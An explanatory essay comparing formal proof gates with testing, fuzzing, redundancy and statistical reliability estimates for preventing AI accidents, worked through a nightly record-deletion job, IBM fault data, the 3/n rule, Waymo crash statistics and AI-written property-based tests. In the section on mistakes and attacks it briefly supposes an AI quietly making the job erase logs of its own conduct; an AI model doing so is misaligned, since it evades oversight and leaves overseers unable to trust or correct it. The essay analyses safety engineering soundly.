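# Testing, fuzzing and redundancy compared with formal proof for preventing AI accidents

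## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI safety?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or other designed system meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must do or must never do. A small program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes applying this to advanced AI with a proof gate, a rule that an AI's code or action takes effect only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification.

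Most software has never been formally proved correct. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that engineers in industry rarely use formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft. They rely instead on ordinary reliability engineering, which means testing the software, keeping spare copies, releasing changes to a few users first and watching what happens.

The choice between formal proof and methods such as testing, fuzzing and redundancy matters more once AI systems write software and act on their own with little human review. Some of the resulting harm will come from attackers or from AI systems with aims of their own, and a proof has clear appeal against a clever opponent. But some will come from plain mistakes, where the need for a proof is less obvious.

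### One job and its safeguards

Suppose a company has to keep customer records for seven years and wants to delete them after that. It asks an AI to write a program that runs every night without supervision and deletes records older than seven years. The program must never delete a younger record.

A specification restates that last sentence in a form a machine can check: for every record the job deletes on a given night, the date stored in the record is more than seven years before that night. A job that deletes nothing satisfies this clause, so a full specification also requires the job to delete every older record. Someone also has to decide which date counts, such as the day the account opened or the day of the last purchase, and when a record from 29 February becomes seven years old.

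With a proof gate, the AI submits the job with a proof that the clause holds for every possible database on every night. The job runs only if the checker accepts the proof. The check could also happen just before the deletions, with the AI submitting each night's list and a proof that every record on it is old enough; Tegmark and Omohundro allow for checking in advance or in real time. Either way, the proof depends on assumptions about things such as the checker, the compiler and the computer's clock, which make up its trusted base.

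A test runs the job on a particular input and looks at the result. The company might fill a practice database with records aged six, seven and eight years and see which ones disappear. The test also needs an oracle to decide whether the result is right. The oracle can be a person, a crash detector or a second program that works out the answer another way. For the deletion job, a good oracle is simple, since it only has to compare the date on each deleted record with the calendar. Property-based testing repeats that comparison over thousands of generated databases, and fuzzing runs the job on many mutated inputs to try to provoke a crash or some other visible fault. A property-based test can check exactly the same statement that a proof establishes, but only on a sample of inputs rather than all of them.

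Redundancy means having more than one of something that might fail. The company could have three versions of the job written separately and delete a record only when at least two of them agree, an approach called N-version programming. Voting helps only if the versions make mistakes on different records. A simpler form of redundancy is a backup from which the company can restore records the job wrongly deleted.

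In a staged rollout, the job handles one customer in a hundred for the first week, then one in ten, then everyone, and the company expands it only if nothing has gone wrong. Monitoring means watching the job as it runs, for example with an alarm that halts it when deletions reach ten times the usual number. Both methods limit how much damage an incorrect program can do before somebody notices, but neither establishes whether the program is correct.

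### Mistakes, attacks and AI with its own ends

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In misuse, a user tells the AI to do damage. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its output will lead to harm. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise between many parties with no single one at fault.

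The deletion job can go wrong in each of the first three ways. A dishonest manager could order the AI to write the job so that it destroys evidence. An AI could quietly make the job erase logs of the AI's own conduct. Or the AI could confuse day and month when it reads a date. Only the last is a non-adversarial error, meaning a mistake made while no one, human or AI, is searching for inputs or gaps that cause harm.

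That class does not quite coincide with what Shah and colleagues call mistakes. They use a very broad notion of what an AI "knows", which takes in biases it absorbed in training and could not put into words. One of their examples of misalignment is a lending system that rejects minority applicants too often. By the same standard, an AI that habitually mishandles leap years because its training data did so would arguably count as misaligned, although nothing in it is hunting for a loophole. So their optimism about mistakes, described below, does not automatically extend to every honest error. (Whether the errors of very capable AI stay honest is a separate dispute.)

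### The accident case for a proof gate

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people control the specification, with AI assistance, while the AI finds the algorithm, writes the code and searches for a proof that the code meets the specification. A checker short enough for a person to read then accepts or rejects the proof. The checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. Checking a proof can be quick even when finding it is extremely difficult, so a simple checker can verify the work of a far more capable AI, and nobody needs to understand either the AI or the proof. Their proposal also includes hardware that blocks unproved code from running.

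Their main argument assumes an adversary. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model has a proof. They reason that, because real computers have only finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. The last step fails if the AI isn't malicious. The violation is still possible, but nothing is trying to cause it, so what matters is how often ordinary use happens to trigger it.

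Part of the case for formal proof also applies to accidents. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that debugging and evaluations cannot guarantee safety because they can prove the presence of problems but never their absence. An honest AI still makes mistakes, and some appear only on rare inputs, which tests tend to miss but a proof covers. This argument about accidents is reasonable, but it is an inference from their paper, which is mostly about terrorists, hackers and hostile machines. A few of their examples do apply directly to accidents, such as an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, which would stop a confused pilot as well as a hijacker.

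*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and others, comes a little closer to the subject. Its co-author Nora Ammann summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model mathematically describes the effects of each possible AI output, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks the output against both before it takes effect. The argument is that testing cannot provide a rigorous numerical guarantee because it cannot cover every input and every future environment. Ammann wants AI in safety-critical uses to meet standards like those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, where accidents are a major concern. Ammann mentions accidents themselves only briefly, as one of the things that secured infrastructure would make society more resilient to. Ammann does not claim that the approach would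 provide complete safety, and thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Ammann would also supplement the proof with a monitor that switches to a simpler system if the world stops matching the model.

The most direct argument for using formal proof to prevent accidents comes from Kleppmann, who is writing about everyday software and does not assume an adversary. He argues that it hardly matters if a language model makes things up when it writes a proof, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, partly because a proof also covers unusual cases that nobody thought to test. This argument treats proof checking as a remedy for unreliability, and anyone who favors testing, fuzzing and redundancy instead has to answer it.

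### The case for ordinary engineering

Shah and colleagues take the opposite view of mistakes. They write that when there is no adversary, standard practices such as testing "can drastically reduce risks", and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They therefore expect much less severe harm from AI mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and set mistakes aside after naming four remedies: improving the AI's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages, and using shields that verify that its actions are safe.

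There are good reasons to rely on testing and redundancy. People already depend on software written by fallible programmers, and most of it works well enough even though almost none has been formally proved correct. For this purpose, an AI that makes honest mistakes is like another fallible programmer. A test that catches a swapped day and month works whether a person or an AI swapped them, and a backup restores a lost record even if nobody knows why it vanished. These safeguards also avoid the work of writing a full specification and a proof.

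Still, the claim covers only severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity. They concede that the good record so far partly reflects how high that bar is. A company's loss of ten thousand customer files falls far below it, and ordinary software's record on losses of that size is not spotless. The comparison with human error also holds only as far as AI mistakes resemble human ones in how often they happen and in how many places the same mistake occurs at once.

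The two approaches also overlap. A shield that checks each night's deletions before they happen is similar to a proof gate, and could be one if it required a proof. Ammann lists the power grid, which Shah and colleagues use to illustrate a mistake, among the places where proof should work well.

Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises a different doubt, that claims for formal verification go too far. Even if an AI is proved safe relative to a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather use that time to work out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library used by about a million developers, but explicitly favours a mixed portfolio that includes formal verification and does not argue that testing is enough to prevent AI accidents. Ammann replies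 that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that proving safety relative to a model at least makes them explicit. Ammann also wants a portfolio, but they disagree about how much proof it should include.

### What changes when nobody is looking for gaps

Honest error can seem like the easy case for formal proof. People usually worry that a specification will leave something out and that an adversary will find the omission, so an imperfect specification seems much less dangerous when there is no adversary.

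In the deletion job example, suppose the company once moved its records to a new database, and the transfer stamped a few recent ones with the date 1 January 1970. Even a job with a flawless proof will delete them, because the stored date is more than seven years old. How bad this is depends on how many records carry a false date. If it is three in a million, the company may never notice. But an attacker who could write to the date field could make the job delete any record. In both cases the proof covers the stored date and not the record's true age, and the cases differ only in how likely the two are to disagree.

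But assuming there is no attacker also helps testing, for the same reason. Suppose the job has a fault that shows up on a fraction *p* of nights, and the company tries it on *n* independently chosen practice nights that resemble real ones. The chance that all of them miss the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that strikes one night in ten, thirty practice nights miss it about 4% of the time. The calculation requires practice inputs to occur about as often as they do in real use, a pattern that engineers call the operational profile. It fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can pick one that triggers even a rare fault. Without an attacker, a fault's rarity does reduce the risk, and the company can use practice nights to estimate what will happen on real ones.

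So the absence of an adversary cannot show that formal proof is better. If anything, it removes the argument Tegmark and Omohundro rely on most.

Each method still has its own advantage. The theorem about the job stays true even if next year's records look nothing like this year's, whereas the old tests may no longer be representative. Tests run the real program on a real machine with real data, so they can reveal problems with the assumptions behind a proof, such as those records from 1970, provided the oracle has an independent source for the true dates.

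### What "enough" means

Kleppmann argues that proofs are rare because, for most systems, the bugs cost less on average than the proof that would remove them. This nearly defines when ordinary engineering is enough, but it doesn't specify whose costs count. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of a bug, so a developer who counts only its own costs will be satisfied too early. A better definition is that ordinary engineering is enough when it reduces the expected harm to everyone affected to a tolerable level and costs less than a proof.

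Expected harm over a year is the number of uses *N*, times the failure rate *p*, times the average harm per failure *H*. Whether tests are enough depends heavily on things outside the program, such as whether there is a backup. Suppose, with invented figures, that the deletion job runs 365 nights a year and wrongly deletes something on one night in 10,000. If restoring the records from a backup costs $20,000, the expected harm is 365 × 0.0001 × $20,000, or $730 a year, and hardly anyone would commission a costly proof to avoid that. If there is no backup and the loss costs $20 million, the expected harm is $730,000 a year, even though the program and its tests are the same.

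A proof also doesn't reduce the harm to zero. If *q* is the failure rate that remains with a proof gate, for example because of wrong dates or a faulty machine, then the gate saves *N* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*. If half of the wrongful deletions come from wrong dates in the database, a proof about the code can save at most half of the total, which is $365 a year with a backup in place.

Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs vastly cheaper. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems asked to write code together with its proof succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and 27% of the time in the proof language Lean. Where a proof costs less than thorough testing, ordinary engineering no longer meets the second condition, however safe it is.

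Averages are also a poor guide when a failure is both enormous and permanent, because even a tiny chance of it may be intolerable when the product *N* × *p* × *H* is small. Shah and colleagues would keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Ammann would require developers to demonstrate safety guarantees above some threshold of risk or capability. For everything less extreme, the answer depends largely on *p*, which the company cannot determine directly from the program and must estimate, usually from tests that found nothing wrong.

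## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

After *n* tests without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than about 3 in every *n* uses. For example, 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10,000, and three million support a rate below one in a million. The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, and nobody can run enough tests for the most dangerous systems.

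### Where a failure rate comes from

Software does not wear out like a brake pad. An ordinary program that starts twice from the same state with the same input will give the same answer twice, so the luck lies in which inputs arrive. The failure rate is the total probability, in real use, of all the inputs on which the program fails:

*p* = Σ P(*x*), summed over every input *x* that makes the program fail.

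The probabilities P(*x*) make up the operational profile. (A language model that picks its words partly at random may fail on an input only some of the time. Such an input contributes P(*x*) multiplied by the chance of failing on it.)

For the nightly deletion job, an input is the date and the state of the database. Suppose the job fails on 29 February, which is one night in 1,461, and whenever another program is still writing to the database at midnight, which happens one night in 5,000. Then *p* is about 0.00068 + 0.0002 = 0.00088, or one night in 1,130. Because *p* depends on how often the failing inputs occur rather than on the number of faults in the code, a program with hundreds of faults on inputs that almost never occur can be more reliable than one with a single fault on a common input.

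The formula also shows that expected harm depends heavily on whether anyone is searching for the fault. If a fault affects one input in a billion, a service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day will fail about once every 1,000 days. An attacker who knows the bad input can supply it every time, which raises the failure rate on the attacker's uses from 10⁻⁹ to 1. An attacker who doesn't know it but can try 1,000 random inputs a second unnoticed should find it in about twelve days. If each failure costs $20,000, the expected harm is 0.002 cents per ordinary use and $20,000 per use by an attacker who knows the input. When no one is trying to trigger it, such a fault can usually stay in the program without much harm, unless the program runs an enormous number of times or a single failure would be catastrophic.

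### How rare most faults are

Real software contains a great many faults of this nearly harmless kind. The classic evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis, in IBM's research journal, of faults that customers reported from 1975 to 1980. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his figures for nine of IBM's most widely used products. The figures group faults by how long a single user would wait, on average, for a given fault to cause a failure.

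| Average wait for one fault to cause a failure | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common groups contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly changed between products, with the 5,000-year group making up 31% to 34% of the faults in each. IBM heard about such rare faults only because it had so many customers. Among 5,000 users, a 5,000-year fault turns up about once a year.

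Cobb and Mills, who were promoting a development method based on testing by expected use, conclude that testers should draw test cases from the operational profile instead of trying to exercise every path through the code. They calculate that this is 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time between failures, because a tester who works path by path is as likely to find a fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use as one that causes failures often. This is good advice if every failure does roughly the same harm, but poor advice if one of the rare faults would wipe a database that has no backup, since tests that imitate ordinary use will almost never reach that fault.

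In Adams's data, testing cannot find a third of the faults, but those faults cause less than 1% of the failures in the table above. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) concludes from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures. He seems to have mistaken the share of faults for the share of failures. His worry would be justified if an attacker were looking for faults, because an attacker has no reason to prefer the ones that cause failures most often.

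These figures describe mainframe software that people wrote roughly fifty years ago, and AI-written code may not have the same mix of faults. But any program will tend toward this mix once users have debugged it for a while, because the common faults show up first and engineers remove them.

### The 3/*n* rule

The rule starts from the earlier formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for the chance that *n* independent tests all pass. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

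(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

To show that the deletion job fails on fewer than one night in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 practice nights without a failure. That many real nights would take 82 years, but if a practice run takes one minute, a single computer can finish them in three weeks.

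Suppose instead that one of the 30,000 tests fails. The 95% limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which is still a usable estimate for the current program. But the company will want to fix the fault, and because that changes the program, it must then start counting tests again from zero.

A clean run shows only that the inputs on which the program fails are, taken together, rare. The program may still have faults, since thirty thousand tests would miss a one-in-a-billion fault 99.997% of the time.

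### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much harder target, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

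Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an even stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If one copy of such a system is tested, the first failure takes an average of 1.14 million years to appear. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces that to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten.

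Engineers normally fix each fault as it appears and watch the failure rate fall, and a statistical model can extend that trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. A flight control system reads about ten inputs a second, so the ten-hour target is one failure in roughly 360 trillion inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, this program would reach that target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

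Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns on a smaller scale in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the system's average time between failures grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the easy faults first, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and improves reliability less when removed. Running several separately written versions of the program does not solve this problem either, because we cannot simply assume that they fail independently.

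Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system needs far less testing time if it receives few inputs in real use and can process them quickly in a laboratory, because the number of inputs is what counts. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, and a system with one input a month after 16 days. This helps with the deletion job, which runs once a night, but not with a flight control system or an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually do more work on each input, and that a person or a program has to check every answer.

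Extremely reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. People learned this by counting failures across many switches in service, a method that doesn't help someone who must decide beforehand whether to turn a system on.

### How long a clean record should last

A company may care less about the failure rate than about how long its luck will hold. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer who begins with no idea of the rate, the chance that a program with *t*₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another *t* hours is

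*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. It must have run for 9,000 hours without a failure before an observer can be 90% sure of the next 1,000. It must have run for a billion to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

An observer who starts with some confidence in the program ends the test with more than one who starts with none. The general formula is ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ, where *a* and *b* describe the starting belief, and *b* has the same effect as extra hours of failure-free running before the test. If *b* is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the test hardly changes the result. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to believe in a million-hour program after a short test, an observer must almost believe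 in it at the start.

That belief needs some basis, and a developer's track record is a weak one. If all *n* earlier projects succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives the next a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, or 92% after ten successes. Even this is generous, since it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the old ones reached the required reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their main message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, against one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. Computers had also become fast enough to simulate very large numbers of tests, which made the number required less of an obstacle. With so many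 simulated tests, the largest doubt is whether the simulator and the oracle are correct, and running more tests doesn't reduce that doubt.

They also pointed out that they had never given a number for the limit of testing, although other writers often cited them for the view that it cannot support claims beyond one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. Some nuclear protection systems could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control involves huge networks of interacting programs.

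### Adding the chance that there are no faults

Proofs, inspections and careful development do not measure a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that they are better understood as evidence that a program has no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula that combines this kind of evidence with testing. Let *c* be the probability that the program has no faults, and let *q* be its failure rate if it does have some. The chance that it survives *n* independent uses is

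*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A program without faults never fails, however large *n* is, so the chance that the program has no faults contributes a constant term, *c*. The other term is the chance that the program is faulty but happens to work *n* times in a row, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Suppose the deletion job has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and would otherwise fail on one night in 1,000. A faulty job has a 2.6% chance of running for ten years, or 3,650 nights, without failing. The overall chance of ten years without a failure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.026, or 90.3%. To support the same figure by testing alone, the company would have to show a failure rate of about one night in 36,000, which would take more than 100,000 practice nights without a failure.

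If the job also runs for 3,000 practice nights without a failure, it is much more likely to be fault-free, because a job that fails one night in 1,000 would pass that test only 5% of the time. By Bayes's theorem, *c* rises from 90% to 99.5%, and the chance of ten years without a failure also rises to 99.5%. A proof and a test can therefore be convincing together even if each would be inconclusive alone.

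In practice nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, assume the worst value it could have. Faults that cause frequent failures would have shown up in the test, and faults that cause almost none do little harm later, so the worst value lies in between. In their example, a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without a failure. If the system had a 50% chance of being fault-free to begin with, the chance that the same fleet has another year without a failure is above 80%, whatever *q* is. If it had a 90% chance, that rises to above 95%. An observer with no idea of the failure rate could only put the chance of a second year without a failure at 50%.

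Rushby and colleagues think this explains how regulators can sensibly approve aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. One type of aircraft may make a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime, but perhaps a thousand test flights before approval. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence for six months of flights with a few aircraft. If those go well, the experience supports another six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory, along with experiments to test whether the numbers work and whether certifiers recognise their own reasoning in it.

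The argument then depends on what justifies *c*. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using either a developer's record of similar products that turned out to be fault-free or a verification step, such as a proof, that is known to catch nearly all faults. Both are shaky, because a product that has never failed may still contain a fault that nobody has encountered. The most useful number would be how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it.

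A proof also does not make *c* equal to 1, because Strigini and Povyakalo count as a fault anything that breaks the real safety requirement in use. By that standard, the job that deletes new records stamped 1970 is faulty even though it correctly follows its specification. For a proved program, *c* is therefore the chance that the proof, the specification and everything in the trusted base are all correct.

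A good value of *c*, like the theorem about the job, does not depend on the operational profile. It still applies at another company with very different records, provided the range of possible inputs and the correct responses stay the same.

### Counting miles

Road testing of driverless cars is the best-known attempt to establish an AI system's safety by counting failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the death rate for American drivers as the benchmark, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

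Real cars will sometimes kill people, which makes the task harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before selling the cars, at least for deaths. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for them. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates for fatal crashes, including five billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, for different degrees of improvement over human drivers.

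The hundred cars were only an assumption. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that size is already in public use, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and chance cannot explain a gap of that size. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

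Waymo's mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's figures, which combine deaths with serious injuries, are strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

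The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and the methods have passed peer review. An independent study, which TechSpot covered in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

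The human benchmark is harder to estimate than Waymo's own record. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways. None of its cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The rate of 0.67 applies to that operational profile and is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in a mountain town in winter.

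### When a clean record stops counting

Even within the right city, the 3/*n* rule assumes that each kind of input is as common in testing as it will be in real use. Suppose the company builds its 30,000 practice nights from copies of real ones in 2025, 2026 and 2027, none of which has a 29 February. If the job fails on that date, it will still pass every test, and the rule will put its failure rate below one in 10,000. The true rate is at least one in 1,461, which is about seven times higher.

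Ladkin gives examples in which the missing input was harder to foresee. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. If earlier users never entered that combination but a new user occasionally does, the program will fail for the new user, despite its perfect history and an almost identical pattern of use. In another case, a developer told assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

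The tests also have to be independent of one another, which is easiest to arrange when the program starts afresh each time, as the deletion job does. In an operating system that runs for months, what happened yesterday can affect whether it fails today. Ladkin considers a client who has 100 million failure-free hours on such a system and wants to claim a failure rate below one in ten million hours. He finds the claim close to impossible to justify, because each run from start-up to shutdown would count as one enormous input, and no two runs are alike. An AI agent that carries notes or memories from one task to the next raises the same problem.

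The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them at random, running twice as many tests makes up for it. But if it misses every failure of one kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind. For example, an oracle that assumes the stored dates are correct will miss the failures in the records from 1970.

Finally, the program must not change. Strictly speaking, an update sets *n* back to zero, even if it is only a small repair. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to an earlier attempt to fix something else, and Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Waymo approves each new release of its software separately, and the release now on the road has driven only some of the company's 271 million miles. Those miles are therefore mainly evidence about Waymo's process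 for producing and approving releases.

For ordinary code, an engineer can often see which parts an update changed and argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining an AI model adjusts numbers throughout the network, so there may be no unchanged part. If the AI wrote the deletion job once, the company can keep running that job, and its test record still applies however often the developer updates the model. But if the AI itself decides each night which records to delete, every new version of the model needs its own evidence. A proof gate avoids this problem because it checks each night's list separately, whichever version produced it.

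With automated testing, the company can run another 30,000 practice nights in three weeks when the model changes, or in a day with about twenty computers. It needs new nights each time, because if the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed the old ones, they are no longer a random sample and the 3/*n* rule does not apply.

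## What do property-based testing and fuzzing find, and what do they miss?

The practice nights behind the 3/*n* rule imitate real use, whereas property-based testing and fuzzing choose inputs to make the program fail. These methods often find a fault much sooner, but a clean run is weaker evidence about the failure rate because the inputs do not follow the operational profile.

### Properties, generators and shrinking

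An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected answer. To test a sorting program, a programmer might give it the list 1, 3, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A property-based test instead states a property that every result should have, such as no number being larger than the one after it, and a library generates the input lists. This helps because, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a programmer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't think of it when writing the program either. The sorting property is still incomplete, since a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

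Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis, the Python library that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, follows the same steps. The programmer writes the property and a generator that describes the inputs. The library draws an input from the generator, runs the program and checks the property. It does this a hundred times by default. If the property fails, the library shrinks the input. It removes an item or makes a number smaller, reruns the program, and keeps the change if the property still fails. It stops when it can find no simpler input that fails.

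For the deletion job, the property is that every deleted record has a stored date more than seven years before the night it is deleted. Suppose the AI's code calculates when a record expires by adding seven to the year. A record from 29 February 2024 would expire on 29 February 2031, a date that does not exist. The code replaces this date with a zero, which the computer reads as 1 January 1970, so the job treats the record as long expired and deletes it on the first night.

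Whether a test finds this fault depends on the generator. Suppose the test pretends that tonight is 1 January 2029 and fills each practice database with ten records. Here are two ways to generate a record's date in Hypothesis:

```python
# A: picks the year, month and day separately
st.builds(date, st.integers(2015, 2028), st.integers(1, 12), st.integers(1, 28))

# B: picks any real date in the same years
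st.dates(date(2015, 1, 1), date(2028, 12, 31))
```

Whoever wrote A stopped at day 28 to avoid producing a 30 February. That also rules out 29 February, so the job will pass however many databases the test tries. B can find the fault, but only two of its 5,114 possible dates trigger it, the leap days of 2024 and 2028. The leap days of 2016 and 2020 don't trigger it because records from those dates are old enough to delete anyway. If B picks dates with equal probability, 100 databases have a 32% chance of exposing the fault and 1,000 have a 98% chance. A third generator that took half its dates from a list of four awkward ones, including 29 February 2024, would have about a 74% chance of exposing the fault in the first database.

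Shrinking then cuts the failing database from ten records to one, dated 29 February, which is almost enough to explain the fault. But the generator that finds the fault fastest also produces the inputs least like real use, so an engineer can't calculate a failure rate from its results.

### An AI agent that writes the properties

Programmers use property-based tests less often than ordinary ones, largely because good properties are hard to think of. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe, Hatfield-Dodds et al., 2025) describes an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that does this work. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties the code seems meant to satisfy, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent judges whether it has found a bug or written a bad test.

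The researchers ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, 30 picked by hand and 70 chosen at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474. The AI then scored the reports, and the researchers set aside the lowest-scoring fifth, drew 50 from the rest and checked them by hand. They judged 56% of the 50 to be valid bugs (95% interval, 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest under a later, better scoring scheme, 18 were valid.

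The estimated cost is $9.93 per valid bug, assuming the lowest-scoring fifth was as good as the rest. If that fifth contained no valid bugs, the overall share of valid bugs would fall to 45% and the cost would rise to about $12, which is still cheap.

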